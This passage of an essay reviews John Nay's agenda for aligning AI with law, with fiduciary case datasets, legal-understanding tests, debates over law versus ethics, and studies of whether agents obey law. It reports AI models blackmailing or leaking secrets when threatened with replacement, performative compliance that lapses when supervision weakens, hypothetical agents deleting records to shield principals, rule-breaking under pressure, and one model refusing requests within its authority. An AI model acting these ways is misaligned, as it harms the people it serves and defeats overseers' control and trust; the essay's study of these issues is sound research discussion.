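| Options | Stay out of the shares; trade and tell the clients; trade and keep quiet. |
| Action taken | The adviser bought shares shortly before recommending them and sold at a profit once the price rose. It told its clients nothing. |
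| Ruling | The practice operated as a fraud or deceit on clients, and the regulator could seek an injunction requiring disclosure. |
| Reward | Negative |

What a model learns from the case depends on which options somebody lists in the record. The Court objected to the secrecy, but if the only options were trading and not trading, a model might learn that advisers must never own what they recommend. If disclosure is also an option, a model can learn a lesson that applies to quite different work, such as that a shopping assistant should mention the commission it gets from a seller. The Court also didn't require proof that the adviser meant to injure its clients or that they had lost money. This makes the case especially useful for AI, since nobody has to determine what a machine intended before giving its action a negative reward.

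The choice of court also matters, because two lower courts sided with the adviser before the Supreme Court reversed them. A record made from either lower court's opinion would have rewarded the secret trading. Anyone who builds such a dataset has to track appeals and later changes in the law.

Experts would label a first batch of decisions by hand. Models trained on that batch would label many more, and Nay hopes the labeled set would eventually be large enough to train AI as well as to test it. He suggests first teaching AI the fiduciary standard across many kinds of relationship, then using ordinary human feedback, in the role of the contract, to fit the AI to a particular principal.

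### Tests that get harder as AI improves

Nay would require developers to show that an AI understands the law before they deploy it, and to show a greater understanding the more capable the AI is. At the lowest level, which he calls "AI-contract", the AI has to perform its task well on data it didn't see in training. Nay treats this as proof that it understands its implied contract with the user. Testing AIs this way was already normal practice. He doesn't expect an AI at this level to keep track of public law.

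At the "AI-standards" level, the AI must also behave well where the contract has gaps. Before releasing an automated investment adviser, for instance, a developer would use simulations to show that the system acts as a fiduciary should. Human advisers take an exam, but an AI could be tested in millions of simulations because each one costs little. At the "AI-public" level, an AI that acts with a good deal of independence must understand all the public law relevant to what it will do. Nay calls this a very difficult threshold and wrote in 2023 that AI hadn't reached it.

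Nay argues that people could still judge the results if AI became a better lawyer than any human. Courts settle disputes about science and technology that judges don't fully understand, and he thinks they could judge a superhuman AI's decisions in the same way. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because judges in technical cases hear opposing experts, each with a motive to expose the other side's mistakes. A court reviewing a superhuman AI would need someone, or another AI, able to find and explain its mistakes.

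### From recognising a breach to avoiding one

Nay tried out part of this in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023). He broke down just over 500 court opinions into states, actions and rewards, using a case about M&T Bank as his worked example. He then tested OpenAI models on the material without giving them any solved examples. Curie, an early GPT-3 model, scored 27%, below the baseline of about 50%. Text-davinci-002 scored 73%, and its successor, text-davinci-003, scored 78%.

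Nay had hoped for this improvement, but the top score is hard to interpret. Text-davinci-003 had also produced the labels that counted as correct answers, and a review of them by paralegals was still pending. Its 78% therefore partly measures how often its answers matched its own labels. Text-davinci-002's score may also be inflated, because the two models are closely related. All three models are long obsolete, and the experiment is now mainly of interest as an early attempt at the method.

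A more recent test, *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), looked at conduct. It gave gpt-4o-mini a written contract setting out its duties and a file listing what the user had authorised, including spending limits and approved sellers. gpt-4o-mini then responded to 47 invented situations. Another language model judged whether each full response met the expected standard, and passed 33 of the 40 consumer cases and all 7 business cases. In all 47 cases, gpt-4o-mini also met a legal requirement on electronic transactions, which involves giving the user a chance to confirm.

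In the more interesting failures, the model was too cautious and refused requests within its authority because of unjustified concerns about authorisation. A human fiduciary who did this would also be failing the client. Only three of the situations involved conflicts of interest, the problem in *Capital Gains*. The model passed all three, but that is too few to say much about its loyalty. Greenwood warns against generalising the pass rates beyond this set of cases.

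By April 2026, GPT-4o-mini was a small, ageing model, far less capable than the strongest models of that year. If it can follow fiduciary duties this well when somebody spells them out, understanding the basic standard is unlikely to be the obstacle to Nay's agenda. Neither experiment tested whether a model can understand all the public law that bears on an agent's work, which is a much larger task, or whether it would apply fiduciary standards without being prompted to, as Nay wants.

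A survey in the same work found that the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok generally don't accept fiduciary duties towards users. Greenwood proposes that companies building agents on these models accept specific duties by contract, which courts might then enforce. Nay, by contrast, wants an AI to learn the standard whether or not anybody owes the duty.

### The agenda beside the essay

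Without the restriction to $L(s)$, the formula describes an intent-aligned AI, one that does whatever is most valuable to its principal. A developer could adopt that part of the agenda and ignore the rest.

Nay writes in the 2025 paper that if the private-law part succeeds by itself, it "likely decreases the expected global reliability and safety", for example by making AI more likely to serve a small group of powerful people. He therefore calls for work on human-AI and society-AI alignment at the same time. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* had put societal alignment first and treated work on intent alignment as, at best, taking resources away from it.

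Nay's own series of tests makes that order difficult, because an AI learns first to carry out its principal's tasks, then to apply standards, and only then to understand public law. He placed this last ability between the models of 2023 and AGI, so it could still arrive before the intent-aligned AGI that the essay warns about. Until then, though, every system would be better at serving its user than at understanding its obligations to everyone else.

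Training an AI on private law, such as contracts, overlaps with training it on public law, such as statutes, because interpreting "reasonable" takes much the same skill in both. Researchers would therefore find it hard to postpone the private-law training.

In 2023, Nay wanted to embed legal concepts in AI generally, though a footnote allowed that a specialised legal AI might guide the main one. The 2025 paper centres on such specialised "Legal and Regulatory AI", which would serve as guardrails for other agents. This is easier to put into practice, because a company can update one legal AI when the law changes and use it to check many agents without retraining them. But the agents themselves might have no more regard for society's values than before, whereas the essay's aim was for AI to internalise those values. Whoever controlled the agents could also switch off the legal AI.

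Nay has a business interest in this version, as the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, which builds AI for legal and regulatory work. He argues that companies will want law-informed AI because they want to avoid liability, which is plausible. It also means he expects companies to buy it partly because of legal penalties, which he set aside as a way for AI to learn values.

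## Is law a good enough guide, and would an AI that knows it obey it?

An AI could know a country's law perfectly and still be dangerous, because the law might be a poor guide to what people value or the AI might not act on what it knows. Commenters raised both worries in October 2022 under Nay's companion post, which presented law as an overlooked way to tell AI what people want.

### Law or ethics

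Nay regards ethics as law's main rival as a source of values for AI, and thinks law wins the comparison on nearly every practical point. A LessWrong commenter answered him point by point:

| Point | Nay's case for law | The commenter's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | No ethical theory is precise enough to guide an AI. Law is usable now. | No single theory of law is precise enough either. Democracies mostly use law to set limits, and people pursue what they value in the space left over. |
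| Testing | Courts constantly test law in real disputes. | The tests take place inside a system that unjust power bends, for example by denying people the vote. |
| Precedent | Law has settled precedent. | Often it doesn't, especially on new technology or between countries. |
| Authority | Government institutions give law an authority that no ethical theory has. | A law isn't legitimate just because a government imposes it. |
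| Change | Legislatures revise law as citizens' views change. | Law follows those views inaccurately, and the views can be bad for women, minorities, foreigners or future generations. |

The commenter agreed that law is useful evidence about human values, but expected an AGI to draw its own conclusions from law, fiction and direct observation together. Nay replied that a country has a current version of its law at any given time, and that court opinions are a widely accepted way of validating it. He identified their main disagreement as whether a law is legitimate if a democratic government imposes it. His arguments depend on the claim that it is, which the commenter rejected.

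"Legitimate" can mean that people ought to accept a decision even if they voted against it, or that the decision is right. To settle conflicts between people, Nay needs law to be legitimate only in the first sense, and a democratic vote is a good reason to accept a decision. But an AI that takes its values from law also needs the law to be roughly right. Kolt and colleagues say a well-aligned AI clearly shouldn't comply with laws that support slavery or genocide. They find it harder to say what an AI should do about a tax law that harms a minority too weak to change it by voting. An AI that chose which laws to follow could also erode the rule of law.

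In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, the legal scholar Boeglin (2026) answers that if law is flawed, people should reform it for everybody instead of giving AI different rules. This is reasonable if the AI only has to obey the law, but it works less well if the AI learns its values from law. A person can obey an unjust law while knowing that it is unjust, but this AI would have no other standard to judge it by. In his 2025 paper, Nay concedes that ethics will have to guide AI where law is silent or prejudiced. Somebody then has to decide which laws are prejudiced, and Nay turned to democratic law because nobody could agree whose ethics to use.

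Law leaves a great deal unregulated. As another commenter pointed out, it isn't illegal to tell a lie or make a child cry. Nay replied that an AI could follow whatever ethical framework its principal chose, but that choosing one for society would take something like an elected council on AI ethics. Boeglin suggests that where the law gives no guidance, an AI could look for the principles behind the rules, fall back on an ethical theory, or defer to its principal. He finds the gaps tolerable because he expects most AI systems to act on somebody's behalf. But deferring to the principal is intent alignment, so on every question the law leaves open, such an AI would behave in the way Nay considers dangerous.

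Laws also differ between countries. A commenter on Nay's earlier EA Forum post *Aligning AI with Humans by Leveraging Legal Informatics* observed that many people in the West would object to an AI aligned with Sharia law, and that Americans might dislike one aligned with Chinese law. The commenter suggested looking for common ground, which is probably easier to find in contract or property law than in the law of marriage or religion. Nay liked the idea. Boeglin sees some benefit in the variation, since countries that distrust American values could train AI on their own law, though he is uneasy about countries whose law discriminates by race or sex. Developers would still have to decide which country's law applies. Kolt and colleagues list as possibilities the places where the AI operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is, and where the people it affects live. If a catastrophe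 threatens everyone, the last of these covers the whole world, which no legislature represents.

Nay's claim about precision holds up better. Boeglin argues that lawyers agree about what is legal much more than people agree about what is ethical, citing evidence that US appeals courts affirm over 90% of district court decisions. That figure exaggerates the agreement, because appeals courts often defer to the trial judge instead of deciding the question afresh. Still, nobody could produce even a roughly comparable figure for moral philosophy.

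### Legible to whom?

*Aligning AI with Humans by Leveraging Legal Informatics* describes law as an engine that turns human values into "legible directives". A commenter on the piece objected that a directive is legible only to particular readers, and the readers of law have always been human. An old example from legal philosophy is a rule against vehicles in a park. People know without being told that it doesn't apply to prams, but an AI that didn't try to follow the spirit of the rule in a way people would recognise might read it quite differently.

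Nay replied that teaching AI to do this was one of his main goals, and he and the commenter ended up largely agreeing. The commenter proposed a useful test in which researchers train a model on legal text, leaving out every decision on one topic or after a certain date, and then see how well it predicts those decisions. They could also check whether feedback from people who know little about the topic improves the predictions. That would matter because people supervising an AI more capable than themselves would be in the same position.

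The worry about whether AI can read the law has become less serious since 2022. In 2025, Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors wrote that leading AI systems already reason about laws in ordinary language with some reliability, without anyone translating the laws into code. But the objection was also about whether an AI would try to follow the spirit of the law, which better reading doesn't settle.

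### Understanding and caring

The commenter who disputed law's legitimacy thought Nay was working on the wrong problem. An AGI will understand what people want, this commenter argued, but "by default it's very unlikely to care". Nay had reasoned in his post that an AGI that learned law would interpret instructions and social values well enough to avoid outcomes that people would hate. This skips a step, because an AGI could understand what people want without caring about it, just as a con artist can understand a victim's wishes and act against them.

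Someone else defended Nay by distinguishing outer alignment (specifying the right goal) from inner alignment (getting the system to adopt it). On this view, Nay was working on the outer problem, the objector was worried about the inner one, and both need work. That is a fair defence of the research, but it doesn't support Nay's conclusion that the risk is lower than people think, because that also depends on somebody solving the inner problem.

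Nay had put the conclusion as an inequality. Write $X$ for an existential catastrophe from misalignment and $U$ for an AGI that understands democratic law, and assume throughout that AGI exists. Nay claimed that $P(X \mid U) < P(X)$. Another commenter accepted this as technically true but thought the difference was tiny, because almost any AGI would understand the law. A line of algebra shows why:

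$$P(X) - P(X \mid U) = P(\text{not } U)\,\big[P(X \mid \text{not } U) - P(X \mid U)\big] \le P(\text{not } U)$$

If there is a 99% chance that an AGI will understand the law anyway, learning that it does can lower the estimated risk by at most one percentage point.

Nay answered that this understanding wouldn't come by itself, because many legal standards and procedures existed only in the minds of experts. He then restated the claim with two more conditions, that the law is entirely human-driven ($H$) and that people have validated how the AGI understands it ($V$):

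$$P(X \mid U, H, V) < P(X)$$

This is narrower and easier to believe. Checks on an AI's understanding could catch a dangerous misreading of the law before anyone deployed the AI. But an AI that understood the law and didn't care about it would still pass. The inequality could also be true for reasons that have little to do with law. A society that keeps machines out of its legislature and carefully examines its AI is probably careful about AI in other ways too.

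### Loopholes and machine-made law

Nay accepts that the letter of the law isn't enough, so he wants AI to follow its spirit. Katalina Hernandez Delgado, an independent researcher, argues in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) that an AI aiming at the letter will find whatever harmful action the wording allows, while one aiming at the spirit has to work out the purpose behind each rule. That takes moral and social judgement, so in Hernandez Delgado's words, law alignment "collapses back into value alignment".

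That goes a little too far. A judge looking for the purpose of a statute can use its text, history and earlier rulings, and a higher court can correct the result. Someone asked simply to do good has much less to go on. An AI following the law would therefore still have to exercise judgement, but that judgement would be narrower and easier to check. Legal text is also an awkward source for learning good faith, since it records many lawyers exploiting loopholes for their clients. Kolt and colleagues suggest that AI developers might adapt the legal profession's own limits on this, such as the rule against frivolous claims. They also warn about "legal zero-days", undiscovered weaknesses in the law that a capable AI might find first.

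An AI that can read the law well enough to follow it may also be able to change it. Nay (2023) tested an early version of this in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*. He gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003 bills before the US Congress and asked it to judge whether each was relevant to a particular public company, explain its answer and state its confidence. When the model judged a bill relevant, it drafted a letter to the bill's sponsor arguing for changes. Nay compared the relevance judgements with hundreds of labelled examples. Most bills don't matter to most companies, so a program that always answered "irrelevant" would have scored fairly well. Text-davinci-003 did better than that baseline, and text-davinci-002 did worse.

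Nay correctly expected models to get better at such work. The experiment measured only whether the model picked the right bills, so it gives no evidence that the letters would have persuaded anyone. It matters to his argument because if a member of Congress adopted the model's wording, a human would still cast the vote, so on paper people would still be making the law, even if a machine had written its content.

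A commenter on the companion post saw a related conflict. Companies that sell AI for legal work are the quickest route to AI that understands law, but they also bring AI closer to shaping it. Nay called this a great point and said researchers needed to work out when AI stops being a drafting tool and starts making substantive law. In his 2025 paper, he still reserves legislation, regulation, court opinions and systematic enforcement for people. If AI systems helped write the law that governed AI, that law would be a weaker check on them. Kolt and colleagues compare this danger to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it.

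### Making obedience part of the design

O'Keefe argued in his 2022 posts that an AI which is only intent-aligned would often break the law for its principal. Suppose a court orders the principal to tell the AI to stop doing something profitable, and the principal gives the instruction but hopes the AI will ignore it. An AI that takes instructions literally would stop, but one that serves the principal's real wishes or interests would probably carry on. The principal might then avoid punishment by telling the court that the AI won't obey. O'Keefe informally asked alignment researchers at OpenAI about this, and all agreed that an intent-aligned agent wouldn't follow an order its principal didn't want followed. The AI could also delete its records or hide the principal's assets, so the case might never reach a court.

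In 2025, O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter developed the idea in a law-review article. They want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents, and to require developers to build agents that refuse illegal acts even when their principals ask for them. They worry most about government, because an "AI henchman" would carry out unlawful orders and legal immunities often protect the state and its officials from lawsuits. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore propose testing agents for obedience to law before a government may deploy them in dangerous roles.

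They share Nay's view of legitimacy and quote him in support. They also say that law should be the main focus when an AI needs constraints beyond its principal's intent, since the alternative is usually values chosen by the AI's developer. But they disagree with Nay's essay about research on intent alignment, which they consider valuable. Until intent alignment is solved, even a principal who sincerely wants a law-abiding AI can't be sure of getting one.

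Kolt and colleagues expect less of the law. They call legal alignment a "lower bound" that a safe AI has to meet, but say other methods are needed as well. They add that an AI can be too obedient. Legislators expect some lawbreaking, and the public may not want a self-driving car to keep to the speed limit in an emergency. Laws written for people also may not cover conduct that is harmless when one person does it but harmful when a billion AI agents do. But human laws could slow AI agents down enough for people to watch them and step in, which would help with Nay's worry that conflicts between AIs would move too fast for human institutions.

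Boeglin says earlier writers treated law as an umpire that calls fouls, and he wants it to be a coach as well. His example is an assistant told to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on the day of the Indianapolis 500, when the top available room costs $1,000. Under agency law, the assistant must not book without proper authority and must put the customer's interests above its developer's commission. It can use methods of interpreting contracts to work out whether the customer wants to see the race or would prefer a cheaper room in the next city. Criminal law forbids it to blackmail the hotelier for a discount. Most of this guidance is about serving one customer well, like the private-law half of Nay's agenda, and only the rule against blackmail protects anyone else.

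Boeglin also considers the objection that nobody can obey every law, since the United States alone has hundreds of thousands of legal provisions. He would let an AI accept some legal risk and concentrate on laws that are regularly enforced and carry meaningful sanctions. This is practical advice for booking a hotel but poor advice for an AI that can escape detection, because it might find that very few laws are regularly enforced against it.

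### Do AI agents keep to the law?

Hernandez Delgado accepts much of the legal case for law-following AI but sees no technical reason why law should be easier to instil in an AI than any other target. The danger is "performative compliance", in which an AI obeys the law during testing and stops when supervision weakens. Hernandez Delgado describes two experiments from 2025 that show how much the set-up matters.

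In one study, researchers at the Luxembourg Tech School gave eight language models 322 prompts that asked for help violating the laws of war, for example by targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the time, and the best refused more than 98% of the time. The prompts asked openly for something plainly illegal, and the models had no competing goal.

In the other experiment, Anthropic put 16 models in simulated companies and gave them harmless business goals. It then threatened to replace them or set their goals against the company's. Every major model blackmailed somebody, leaked secrets or did something else harmful in at least some runs, though nobody had asked it to. Telling the models not to do these things reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it. Some of the scenarios were extreme, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary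 use. But the models sometimes acknowledged the prohibition in their written reasoning before breaking it, as the commenter who distinguished understanding from caring would have predicted.

Kolt and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that, with few exceptions, tests measured how well AI does legal work rather than whether it obeys the law. An early exception was *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which gives agents innocent requests in 600 categories across six areas of EU law and checks whether the actions they choose are legal. It found that current alignment methods fall short of the legal reliability that trustworthy agents need. The benchmark examines single actions, so it can't catch an agent that breaks the law through a series of steps.

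Several newer tests put obeying the law in conflict with finishing the task. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) introduces one that tracks all of an agent's actions, because a final answer can look compliant even when the agent skipped a required authorisation along the way. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found that agents tend to put finishing the task ahead of complying with US copyright law. *ScrapeBench* (November 2026) tests whether agents respect websites' bans on automated copying, including when a user tells them to ignore the terms. It also counts needless refusals and gives 180 people a comparable test. The human comparison is useful because people ignore such terms too, and an AI that ignores them no more often than people do poses a different problem from one that ignores them far more often.

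The result most awkward for Nay is from *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), which tested twelve language models under workplace pressure as purchasing assistants for a company. Financial incentives, demands from managers, pressure from employees and news of how others had fared each caused large failures to comply, even when the rule was in the models' standing instructions. Stating the penalty for a violation could make compliance worse, because it turned a duty into a financial calculation, in which an agent has a reason to break the law if the fine is smaller than the saving.

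Nay leaves punishment out of his method for controlling AI, which fits this finding. But he also says an AI should learn from data on the consequences of breaking the law, which could teach it the penalty for each violation. Developers might do better to train it on what the courts prohibited and leave out the size of the fine.
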